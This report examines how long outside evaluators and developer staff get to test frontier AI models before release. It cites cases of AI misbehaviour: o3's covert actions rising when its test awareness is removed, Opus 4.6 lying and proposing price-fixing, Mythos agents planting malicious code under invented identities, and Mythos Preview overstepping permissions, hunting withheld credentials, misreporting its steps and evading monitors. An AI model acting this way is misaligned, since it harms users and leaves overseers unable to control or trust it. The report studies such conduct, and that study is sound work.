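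Apollo Research did not say which experiments it had in mind, but its May 2026 policy post, *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, describes some that would fit. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of the model o3, which behaved better when it thought it was being tested. Removing passages in which o3 suspected a test raised the rate of covert actions (roughly, misbehaviour that the model conceals) from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

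An evaluator can't edit a model's reasoning through ordinary outside access. Reading the reasoning can also miss signs that the model suspects a test, since it may not write down that suspicion. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, in which tools that read the model's internal state found unstated awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness.

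Anthropic's own staff had tools of this kind for Opus 4.6. They suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test and repeated several evaluations. According to Apollo Research, they found some increase in certain forms of misaligned behaviour. Apollo Research now asks developers that use such a method to give outside evaluators equivalent access. If the experiments Apollo Research abandoned were of this kind, it lacked access as well as time, and more time with the same access might not have changed the outcome.

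AISI published its findings on the model with a warning, while Apollo Research chose not to offer its results as evidence. Neither saw serious misbehaviour, and both worried about evaluation awareness. However, AISI recorded the model mentioning a test in 2.3% of interactions, while Apollo Research observed high levels of awareness. They may have tested different checkpoints, but it is more likely that AISI's scenarios looked more like real work. AISI also asked narrower questions, and the answers to several of them, such as how often the model refuses safety research compared with its predecessors, are useful even if the model suspects a test. AISI's clean result on sabotage has much the same weakness as Apollo Research's.

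Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without an assessment from Apollo Research. It judged the model to be well aligned based on its own tests, which AISI's findings largely supported, and said it remained interested in working with Apollo Research. *when the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the episode should have caused alarm but that the card buries it as a procedural footnote. Saying the card buries it is a little unfair, because Anthropic gave the episode its own heading and began by admitting that the work was inconclusive. But a short list of third-party assessments near the end of the card includes only CAISI and AISI. The critique also attributes the outcome to evaluation awareness alone and omits the time that Apollo Research said it would have needed.

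### Useful findings from short tests

CAISI had one week to test the cyber abilities of Opus 4.6. Working with other parts of the US government, CAISI had the model attempt hundreds of challenges on its own and help specialists with real tasks. According to Anthropic, this work uncovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source and proprietary software, which CAISI planned to report to the software's maintainers.

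A week was enough for CAISI to show that the model can help find vulnerabilities, because showing this took only one real example. If CAISI had found nothing, readers would have had to ask whether the model lacked the ability or the testers needed more time to bring it out. Short testing windows are therefore much better at showing that a danger exists than at ruling one out, and a developer deciding on a release usually wants to rule dangers out.

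CAISI also had one week of access to each of the two models for biology testing. For Opus 4.6, this may have been the same week as the cyber tests, since Anthropic gives no dates. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic says the week included at least two to three days of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help from the model. System cards rarely separate the length of access from the time people spent probing. Anthropic says CAISI wanted to know whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and useful ideas to experts, but it reports neither a result from the biology sessions nor any comment from CAISI on whether a week was enough.

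In another short test of Opus 4.5, a single expert in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned the model over two days. Anthropic reports that the expert found some of the model's ideas for enhanced biological threats creative and credible, which had not happened with earlier models. Anthropic treated this as a preliminary early warning and planned to follow up.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a panel of more than a dozen experts, who found the model useful for summarising literature and producing many ideas quickly. However, it did not consistently offer new insights, and it presented good and implausible ideas with similar confidence. The two results concern different models, so they need not conflict. Still, one person's impression after two days is weak evidence either way, and was mainly useful as a reason to investigate further.

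Anthropic also had to choose between testing for longer and testing the final version. Red-teaming and trials with human participants take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran these slower tests on an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.5 without the usual safety training. It then compared the automated test scores of the snapshot and the released model, and concluded that the two were equally capable. This is a sensible way to allow more time for testing, provided that the automated tests would detect any difference that matters to an expert.

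SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 also answered some questions clearly, though refusals spoiled its protein-design tests.

Outside testers sometimes find useful things they weren't looking for. Andon Labs ran Opus 4.6 in a simulated vending machine business to see how much money it could make. Anthropic reports that the model achieved the best result so far, partly by proposing price-fixing to competitors and lying to suppliers. It also told a customer that a refund was on its way, then considered never paying it. The model's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise profit, and Anthropic warned customers to be careful with such wording.

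### The cards of September 2026

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is generally available and blocks risky requests in fields such as biology and computer security. Mythos 5.1 allows more of these requests and is available only to vetted users.

Three outside firms attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards, and Anthropic describes their effort in three different ways:

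- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests.
- 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts, some automated and some by hand.
- Gray Swan aimed an automated attacker at 24 pieces of vulnerable code and 200 questions.

The 74 hours could be nine working days for one person or a single long day for a team. At almost 90 requests an hour, some of the work was presumably automated. Trajectory Labs never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one by asking Fable 5.1 for harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical parts. Anthropic thinks weaker models could achieve similar results unaided.

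For automated attacks, the number of attempts is probably more informative than the number of days. Anthropic doesn't say how long 10a Labs or Gray Swan had, so readers of the card can't tell whether they had more or less time than earlier testers. Seventy-four hours is very little compared with the time attackers will have after release.

AISI had no time with Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to provide the model, which caused concern inside AISI and the British government. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic. Neither side said whether AISI would get the model later, and the article gives no reason for the decision.

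A few weeks earlier, AISI had reported cyber tests in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. The previous model, Mythos 5, accounted for 17 of those actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards, and said the set-up did not reflect commercial use. According to Ticong, Anthropic accepted that failures in both security controls and model behaviour had contributed, paused some outside cyber evaluations, and tightened its containment and monitoring.

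That pause might explain why AISI did not test Mythos 5.1, but this is a guess. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to selected organisations in the United States, although AISI tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction.

AISI can do some of the same work after a release, but with less effect, because people are already using the model by the time the developer changes its safeguards. AISI may also have poorer access. Charnock and colleagues point out that when evaluators have only the commercial version, safeguards hide the model's full ability and usage limits may allow too few runs for reliable statistics. Here the commercial version was Fable 5.1, which blocks much of what AISI would want to measure.

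METR, by contrast, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before its release, as it did with Opus 5.5. That was longer than AISI or CAISI reportedly had with Opus 4.6, but AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, so access to Anthropic's models has not moved in a single direction. AISI's testing periods of under a week, eight days, three working days and none don't establish a steady decline either, because Anthropic released several other models between February and September, and AISI tested at least one of them.

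### Missing figures

miclchen lists only models for which someone has published a length of access, and warns that they may not be representative. The list runs to April 2026 and has thirteen entries, of which eight are for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and one for Google. It has none for Meta or xAI. Apollo Research says that it has worked with all the frontier developers on evaluations before release, yet the only entries that mention it are for two Anthropic models. Much of its testing has therefore left no public figure on that list.

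It is hard to know whether this gap makes testing windows look longer or shorter than they usually are. A developer that gave an evaluator two days has an obvious motive not to disclose it. But some short windows are public because the evaluator insisted on explaining the limits of its testing, as Apollo Research did, and an evaluator with plenty of time has less reason to mention it. Refusals of access are especially easy to miss. AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 became known because people spoke to a newspaper.

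Gaps remain even for models with published figures. AISI spent three working days testing Opus 4.6 for misalignment. Anthropic writes that AISI and CAISI between them also assessed dangerous capabilities and safeguards, so AISI may have spent longer on the model overall. Anthropic also doesn't say how many people took part, so three working days could mean 24 tester-hours for one person or 240 for ten. For nuclear risks, Anthropic relies on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which has tested its models since 2024, but Anthropic publishes none of those results.

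OpenAI has explained in some detail how it uses outside testers, but it gives a duration only for the outside review of its methods for gpt-oss, which it calls "multi-week". For GPT-5 and an earlier agent product, it asked a panel of biology experts to try their own scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing. The experts then scored how much the model would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours or days the experts had.

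The longest testing periods on record belong to large red-teaming programmes. miclchen notes that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch. For GPT-4o, red-teamers had access to various snapshots from early March to late June 2024, roughly ten weeks before the 13 May launch and six weeks after it. These dates cover whole programmes, and any one expert may have joined late or worked for an afternoon, so comparing them with AISI's three working days is weak evidence that outside testing has shrunk from months to days. Similarly, Google's outside testers could query Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", but nobody has published how much of that time they used.

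## What developers disclose about their internal testing time

Developers have their own models for longer than outside evaluators do, but how much longer depends on which period one counts. An internal team may have some version of a model for months, spend part of that time on dedicated safety tests, and have the version that is released for only the last few days before release.

When developers don't disclose how long their staff had a model, the dates on which outsiders got access set a minimum, because a developer can't share a checkpoint before it has one. OpenAI's staff must have had some version of GPT-5 at least 28 days before its release, and some version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at least 15 days before. For GPT-4o the minimum is about ten weeks, based on when the more than 100 outside red-teamers described in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* got their first snapshots. Staff may have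 had these models for much longer.

The table keeps the three lengths of time apart. A dash means that the accounts discussed below give no basis for a figure.

| Model | Staff had any version | Dedicated safety testing | Staff had the released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 7 months | From August 2022, in several rounds | Tested on 10 March 2023, days before launch |
| o3 | At least 3 weeks, probably over 3 months | – | – |
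| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | At least 15 days | – | At least 12 days, of which 7 followed a bug notice |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 42 days | Throughout the later stages of training, plus a 24-hour review | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | – | About 3 months at most |

### Seven months with GPT-4

GPT-4 has the longest testing period in the table. The model finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and OpenAI tested and improved it until its launch in March 2023. OpenAI also began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually worked with more than 50, in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education.

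The model changed a good deal during those seven months. OpenAI describes an early version, GPT-4-early, which could follow instructions but had few safeguards, and a later one, GPT-4-launch, which had further training to make it helpful and harmless. The outside experts used GPT-4-early and some forerunners of GPT-4-launch. OpenAI's staff ran their adversarial tests of GPT-4-launch on 10 March 2023, only days before its public release, though they had tested several similar versions in the weeks before. The seven months therefore include time spent testing earlier versions as well as the one released.

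The Financial Times (2023) reported that the outside experts each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months. If that range held for 50 experts, they spent between 500 and 2,000 hours in total, and the higher figure is about a year of full-time work for one person. OpenAI's account does not include a comparable count for its own staff, who presumably spent far more.

OpenAI started looking for outside evaluators for GPT-4 in the month that training ended, although some may have joined much later. GPT-4 therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's own staff had a big head start, either. Their advantage was that they could work on the model every day and change it in response to what they found.

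### Claude Mythos Preview: a day of review and six weeks of use

Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, that an early version of the model went into internal use on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, for defensive work, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

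Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier developers use their most advanced models internally for "weeks or months" of testing and improvement before a possible release, and they give Mythos Preview as an example. That is plausible for the industry, but the only case with a date is at the lower end of the range.

During the 42 days of internal use, staff used the model mainly for their own work, such as coding, so that period doesn't show how long safety testing took. Anthropic also tested the model for safety throughout post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour. It doesn't say how many days that testing took, but estimates that the alignment assessment took "many hundreds of hours of expert time". Five hundred hours would occupy twelve people for about a week, or one person for about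 three months.

The only part of this testing with a definite length is a review before internal use. Anthropic used to let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview was improving so fast that Anthropic feared a misaligned model might do damage from inside the company's systems. For 24 hours, it therefore kept the model out of internal coding tools and restricted it to a small group of testers.

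A team from alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel. Among other things, the team:

- ran a larger version of Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, and repeated them with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed;
- checked whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities;
- gave the model a week's worth of real requests that staff had made to coding agents, and monitored its responses;
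- tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or Anthropic's most important cryptographic keys.

The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. The model refused to help with theft of the weights or keys, even under pressure. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out. The team recommended going ahead, and research leaders lifted the block.

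The review missed the worst behaviour. Over the following weeks, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one, the model posted internal code on a public page against the user's wishes. In another, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation running on a server, and it stopped every similar evaluation, including other users'. Early versions also searched computer memory for login credentials that Anthropic had withheld. Anthropic thinks the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means, not pursuing a hidden goal.

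Anthropic gives several reasons why the review failed to catch this. The automated tests could not realistically simulate very long working sessions, where the problems arose. A small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of work that the whole company would give the model. The 24-hour limit also led the team to focus on the most blatant failures. More time would have helped the team look for subtler failures and perhaps test more varied work, but it would not have helped much with long sessions until Anthropic had built better tests.

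The behaviour was also rare. Anthropic put the rate of clear cover-ups by earlier versions below one in a million transcripts from its coding product. By the same arithmetic as for AISI's sabotage tests, finding a behaviour that occurs once in a million runs takes about three million runs. A large test programme can manage the 30,000 or so runs needed to find a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000, and Anthropic's whole alignment assessment generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts. But a company is much more likely to get three million runs from everyday use than from tests.

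So internal use was in effect Mythos Preview's longest and most informative test. But the model could already do damage by then, which is the general danger that METR's essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes. On that view, the testing that matters happens before internal deployment, which for Mythos Preview means the tests during training and the 24-hour review. The six weeks between the start of internal use and the announcement came too late to prevent an accident in the first week.

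Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first used them. It still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, rehearsing on an earlier snapshot so that the 24 hours aren't spent fixing broken tests.

### What safety frameworks and risk reports require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic describes the third version, from February 2026, as tying its requirements to a model's capabilities and a publication schedule, not to a number of days of testing. Earlier versions required Anthropic to decide what level of protection each model needed. Anthropic must still say whether a model crosses certain capability thresholds, but it now also publishes Risk Reports covering all its models together, which it expects to issue every three to six months. When it releases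 a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis.

Anthropic says that it generally evaluates several snapshots of a model. It bases its judgement on the release candidates and the trend during training, and a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final determination. The internal team has therefore probably followed a model for some time, but readers can't tell from this how long the team had the last snapshot.

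The schedule can also delay public risk assessments of models that staff already use. A Risk Report has to cover models in internal use if Anthropic determines that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The most capable model in the February 2026 report was Claude Opus 4.6, although staff began using an early version of the stronger Mythos Preview that month. The public could not read any assessment of Mythos Preview's risks until Anthropic published its analysis on 7 April, six weeks after staff began using the model.

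Anthropic's next report, from August 2026, left a shorter gap. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it didn't cover events after 15 July. He thinks a month's delay would have been fine a year earlier but has become "quite a while". The report covered an unreleased system called Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

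Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, but its staff used it heavily for coding and other work. The company told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Lead time can't be calculated for such a model because it has no release date. If outside testing happens only before releases, outsiders may never test the model, even though staff can keep using it indefinitely.

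OpenAI's policy for severe risks is its Preparedness Framework. Under it, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results, judges whether a model has reached a "High" level of risk in areas such as biology or cyber attacks, and advises the company's leaders. The system cards for o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max include the group's judgments but not the dates of the tests they were based on.

OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* gives some indirect evidence about o3. It invited outside researchers to study the company's "next frontier models", and applications closed on 10 January 2025, about three months before o3's release. The invitation mentions OpenAI's series of reasoning models but not o3 by name. If o3 was one of the models on offer, as seems likely, OpenAI had a version fit to share by about then, and its staff had the model for more than three months before the public did, whereas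 METR had it for three weeks.

Internal analysis doesn't always end at launch either. OpenAI added a section on o3's written reasoning to the model's system card on 24 April, about a week after release. Anthropic planned to publish its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 shortly after that model's launch. These dates don't show that the tests themselves were late, but readers could not have seen the full internal analysis on release day.

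Maheshwari and colleagues want a risk report every time a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They point out that laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice already cover risks from internal use. The timing of the published analysis would then depend on when internal use starts instead of when the model is released.

### METR's 60-day allowance

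The most specific figure for how long OpenAI uses models internally before release is an assumption made by METR. METR needed it in November 2025 to estimate how capable OpenAI's models could become within six months of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It could measure that model, which was about to be released, but OpenAI might already have been using equally capable models for some time. If so, OpenAI would be further along the capability trend than the release date suggested.

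METR dealt with this by treating the measured ability as if OpenAI had reached it 60 days earlier. The projection went as follows:

1. METR resampled its data on past models many times, to get a range of plausible growth rates and a range of plausible time horizons for the new model.
2. In each sample, it moved the new model's time horizon back by 60 days and extended the growth from there.
3. For each future date, it took a value higher than 97.5% of the results.

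A simplified form of the calculation for one sample is:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^((t + a)/d)

Here h₀ is the time horizon METR measured, t is the number of days since the model's release, d is the horizon's doubling time in days, and a is the allowance for earlier internal use. METR compared the model with two trends, one with a doubling time of seven months and a more recent one with a doubling time of four months. A 60-day allowance raises the projection by about 22% on the slower trend and about 41% on the faster one. A 15-day allowance would raise it by about 5% and 9%, respectively.

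The assumed period of internal use was four times METR's lead time of 15 days, but this doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's staff had four times as long to test the model.

METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything about the subject. OpenAI later shared confidential information, which METR says allowed "a more confident determination". METR did not publish that information and said only that it still considered its upper limit of 20 hours justified, which doesn't reveal the actual number of days. The limit was about 49% higher than METR's worst-case projection of 13 hours 25 minutes. On the four-month trend, that margin is equivalent to about 70 more days of internal use. METR's worst case probably included faster growth, which would make the margin smaller in days, but OpenAI's true lead could have been shorter or somewhat longer than 60 days without changing the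 conclusion.

The allowance also applies to the use of "similarly-capable models", which need not include GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself, and it doesn't indicate how long safety testing took. OpenAI could have used such a model for 60 days while its safety staff spent one week or ten weeks testing it.

METR had good reason to choose a generous figure, because an underestimate would have made its forecast look safer than it was. The 42 days for Mythos Preview suggest that 60 days was not excessive, although that model came from a different company five months later and the period ended with a limited release. The four-to-one ratio is best read as METR's cautious guess about how far ahead insiders might be.

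### What days do not capture

Insiders can also do more in a day than outsiders can. Anthropic could start a dozen checks at once for its 24-hour review because it had the people and computing power ready. Besides its test transcripts, it automatically screened a significant fraction of the transcripts from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. No outside evaluator in the earlier sections had data like these training transcripts, and they would not have gotten it through a longer access period.

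Developers also build tests from their own past work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes 20 problems that each held up a major OpenAI project for at least a day. The model gets the old code and records and has to work out what went wrong. Another test asks the model to reproduce changes that OpenAI's engineers made to the company's code. These tests directly measure whether a model could do the work of OpenAI's staff. An outsider could not build them without OpenAI's records, and OpenAI can run them on every new checkpoint because they already exist.

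Developers can also compare a model's scores with those of its earlier checkpoints, which an evaluator with a single checkpoint cannot do. The Opus 4.6 card, quoted in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a check for sandbagging. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a version without safeguards. An older model graded them, and a researcher read the suspicious ones. Staff also looked at cases where scores had dropped sharply between checkpoints, because a model that starts failing at something it could do before may have learned to hide the ability.

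One outside test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how these advantages may affect results. A feature called compaction condenses the model's earlier work so it can continue tasks that exceed the amount of text it can normally handle. Irregular, a security firm, tested the final checkpoint on cyber attacks. It had the software for compaction but could not experiment with it extensively "in the time given". It found the model about as capable as GPT-5, or slightly less. The model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium and 1 hard.

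OpenAI's staff, who let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use compaction freely in their own cyber tests, came to a different view and judged it the most capable model at cyber tasks that OpenAI had released. It passed all four simulated network attack scenarios for which OpenAI reports results for both it and GPT-5, all of which GPT-5 had failed.

Irregular and OpenAI used different tests, which may explain part of the difference. METR found no significant gain from compaction during its testing period, and Apollo Research found small and inconsistent gains. But OpenAI credited compaction with much of the improvement in two of its own cyber tests. Testers who already know how to use a new feature can get more done in a week than testers who first have to learn it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended that the company keep making sure outside testers can bring out a model's full ability.

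By early 2026, Anthropic's models had done so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests were no longer very informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its judgement that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers mainly on a survey of 16 employees. These employees had used the model in their own work and knew it better than an outsider could after a fortnight. But the sample was small, and their employer had an interest in the answer. Anthropic itself calls such reports from internal users "inherently subjective".

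### When insiders run short of time too

Developers' own testers lose much of their time advantage over outside evaluators when the final version of a model arrives late. In its biology tests of Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic ran expert red-teaming and trials with human participants on an earlier snapshot, "due to their longer time requirement", and relied on automated scores to link the results to the released model. It did the same for Claude Opus 4.5.

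Even with all its staff and computing power, Anthropic chose not to run its slowest tests on the version it released. Testing the final version that way would have required Anthropic to delay the release or stop changing the model sooner. Outside evaluators have to make the same compromise for the same reason.

The compromise is more reasonable for abilities than for behaviour. A model's knowledge of biology probably changes little in the last weeks of training, and automated tests can check this, but its behaviour can change a great deal. Anthropic adjusted the training of Mythos Preview several times because of the incidents in internal use, and it considers the final model "greatly improved". Early testing is meant to allow such corrections, but each one produces a new version, and evidence about the old version's behaviour, good or bad, no longer applies directly. A developer that keeps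 correcting its model until just before release will have the least time to test the version it releases.

Mistakes can also use up the remaining time. METR received the bug notice for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven days before the release and six days before OpenAI published its system card. If the bug also affected OpenAI's own results, its staff had to repeat their work in the same few days, though they could do so faster with automated tests ready to run. Similarly, Anthropic reports that late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

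For some recent models, developers had at most a limited lead in testing time over outside evaluators. Anthropic says the training data for Claude Mythos 5.1 run to June 2026, so the finished model can't have existed before that month. Anthropic published the model's card on 1 September, so its staff had the finished model for three months at most, and probably much less, since they still had to complete the training after collecting the data. METR had ten business days, or two calendar weeks. Anthropic's staff therefore had at most six or seven times as long as METR, and they could have had little more time than METR if the last training run ended in mid-August.

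The same people also have other models to test. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1, so its internal teams were probably working on both at once. Some staff at AI companies have complained to journalists about this kind of rush.

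## What staff and testers have told journalists about haste

Most of the published complaints come from people at or close to OpenAI. The best-known account is Cristina Criddle's April 2025 report in the Financial Times, which Goldbach republished in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025). Eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety tests said that the tests had become less thorough, with too little time and too few resources to find and reduce risks. Criddle also reported that staff and outside groups had recently had days for work that once took months.

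### From six months to under a week

The report contrasts two OpenAI models. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, while some testers of o3 had less than a week. The complaints differ in whom they concern, and the sources are often vague about it:

| Complaint | Who made it | Whose testing it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are less thorough and short of time and resources | Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing | Staff and outside groups |
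| Under a week for safety checks on o3 | People familiar with the matter | "Some testers", who could be either |
| More thorough tests when the technology mattered less | Someone testing o3 | Unclear |
| Some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities surfaced only after two months | Someone who tested GPT-4 | Unclear |
| OpenAI tests checkpoints and then releases a different version | A former member of its technical staff | Everyone who tests before release |
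| OpenAI gave only an older model extra training to test for misuse | The newspaper, with comment from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher | Staff |

The six-month figure for GPT-4 roughly matches OpenAI's own dates. The figure for o3 is harder to explain, because METR had about three weeks with the model. Either other testers got access later than METR did, or the sources were counting from the arrival of a newer version.

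If the "under a week" figure covers only a newer version of o3, it isn't comparable to the six months, which cover any version of GPT-4. OpenAI's staff probably had some version of o3 for more than three months. OpenAI acknowledged that its testing periods had become shorter, but the reduction was probably smaller than "six months to under a week" suggests.

The remark that testers took two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities is the best argument in the report for longer testing. A team using the same methods for one week would have missed them. However, the source didn't name the abilities, and GPT-4's testers were exploring an unfamiliar kind of model. Testers with ready-made tests might find the same abilities in days. The example is therefore most relevant to new abilities that nobody has written a test for yet.

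The complaint about extra training concerns work that outsiders could hardly do themselves. OpenAI had committed to customising its models, for example by training them on virology data, to see how much they could help someone make a virus more transmissible. The Financial Times reported that it had done this only to a limited extent and with an older, less capable model. Such tests need special data, outside experts, engineers and computing power. Adler said that skipping them could lead AI companies to underestimate the worst risks. OpenAI later ran an experiment of this kind on gpt-oss.

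### GPT-4o: a launch date before the tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Three people told The Washington Post, in a report the Sun Journal also carried, that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

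A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, confirmed much of this. The tests took place in a single week, which the representative called sufficient but "squeezed". The team had known that time would be short and had prepared for it:

- In April it agreed a fallback plan with company leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.
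- A few weeks before the launch it began rehearsing, so that testing could start as soon as the model arrived.
- It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.
- It warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

The fallback plan was sensible given how little time there was to react. OpenAI could have switched versions in a day, whereas retraining might take weeks. But the plan would only work if testing revealed problems before the launch.

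Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, put the testing time at nine days. According to one source, staff worked more than 20 hours a day and pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches at the safety teams' request, but said this date could not move. Other sources said this was because OpenAI wanted to launch before Google's developer conference on 14 May. OpenAI denies this and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

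Measured in tester-hours, nine 20-hour days equal about a month of ordinary work, or 22 working days. But exhausted people are likely to miss things, and working longer days doesn't make a slow experiment finish sooner.

The tests were not entirely finished or verified when GPT-4o launched, according to the same source, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe to release. A researcher later found that the model's ability to change people's minds seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium", and its policy ruled out releasing a model rated "high". The company replied that the higher scores came from a flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's real risk.

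Even if OpenAI is right about the flaw, its staff were still arguing over a rating they should have settled before the launch. OpenAI also pointed to the hundreds of millions of people who had used GPT-4o safely. That is reassuring about everyday use, but it is weak evidence against rare harms, and harm from persuasion would be especially hard to notice.

Outside testers don't seem to have always had less time than staff. OpenAI gave outside red-teamers ten weeks with early snapshots before the launch, far longer than the preparedness team had for its final tests, although staff could presumably use the snapshots too.

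Kahn and colleagues heard similar complaints about o1, which OpenAI released as a preview that September. One source said many teams thought the model was not ready, and that staff were still adjusting it after launch to make it safer and more helpful. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, members of the OpenAI board's safety committee, replied that the release demonstrated rigorous evaluations at every step of development.

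### How well OpenAI's replies hold up

OpenAI told the Financial Times that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly through automated tests. This explanation is reasonable up to a point. AISI learned a lot about Claude Opus 4.6 in three working days because it had its tests ready, and a company that has automated its older tests can repeat them on a new model in far less time than people needed in 2022.

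But automated tests mostly check for problems that somebody has already thought of. Two weeks after the newspaper's report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the automated evaluations missed the problem. Some human testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users in trials liked it, then withdrew it a few days later.

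More days of testing might not have prevented this, because OpenAI had warning signs and discounted them. Still, it shows why automation can't replace all the time people spend testing. OpenAI says its internal experts spend "significant time" with each new model to catch problems that automated tests miss.

OpenAI responded to the complaint about checkpoints by saying that the versions it tested were "basically identical" to those it launched. If that is true, the complaint is much weaker. A recent checkpoint that passes its tests by a wide margin is also good evidence about a slightly later version. But readers need a published comparison to judge how similar the versions are, such as the one Anthropic made for Claude Opus 4.5. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi argued that the results in OpenAI's card for the full o1 model did not reflect the version it released. METR's evaluation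 of o3 also used earlier checkpoints.

OpenAI also said that its reports made its methods transparent, and that there was no agreed recipe for the kind of extra training Adler wanted. The second point is fair. The first is weaker, because The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that the safety report for o3-mini mentions a biology result from a specially trained GPT-4o but none from newer models. The report therefore disclosed the test OpenAI ran but didn't show how dangerous the newer model could become. CyberScoop found that OpenAI had published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which came out the same month as the Financial Times report.

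OpenAI's broadest reply was that it had not lowered its standards. In 2024 a spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners" on GPT-4o, and in 2025 its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times report, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, a policy that can't show how long staff had spent on recent tests. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the new version also dropped mass manipulation and disinformation from its critical risks. These overlap heavily with persuasion, the risk on which staff had disputed GPT-4o's rating. Removing a risk is different from rushing the tests, but it makes it harder to argue that the standards stayed the same.

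After GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to allow more time for these tests. Nine months later, the Financial Times's sources said that testers had only days. OpenAI defended the shorter periods in its reply but did not say that it had kept the promise.

### Testimony from 2026

Newer testimony covers more companies but includes less about testing time. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Their main worry was keeping the models under control. Some models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them, and running the same tests for longer would not solve that.

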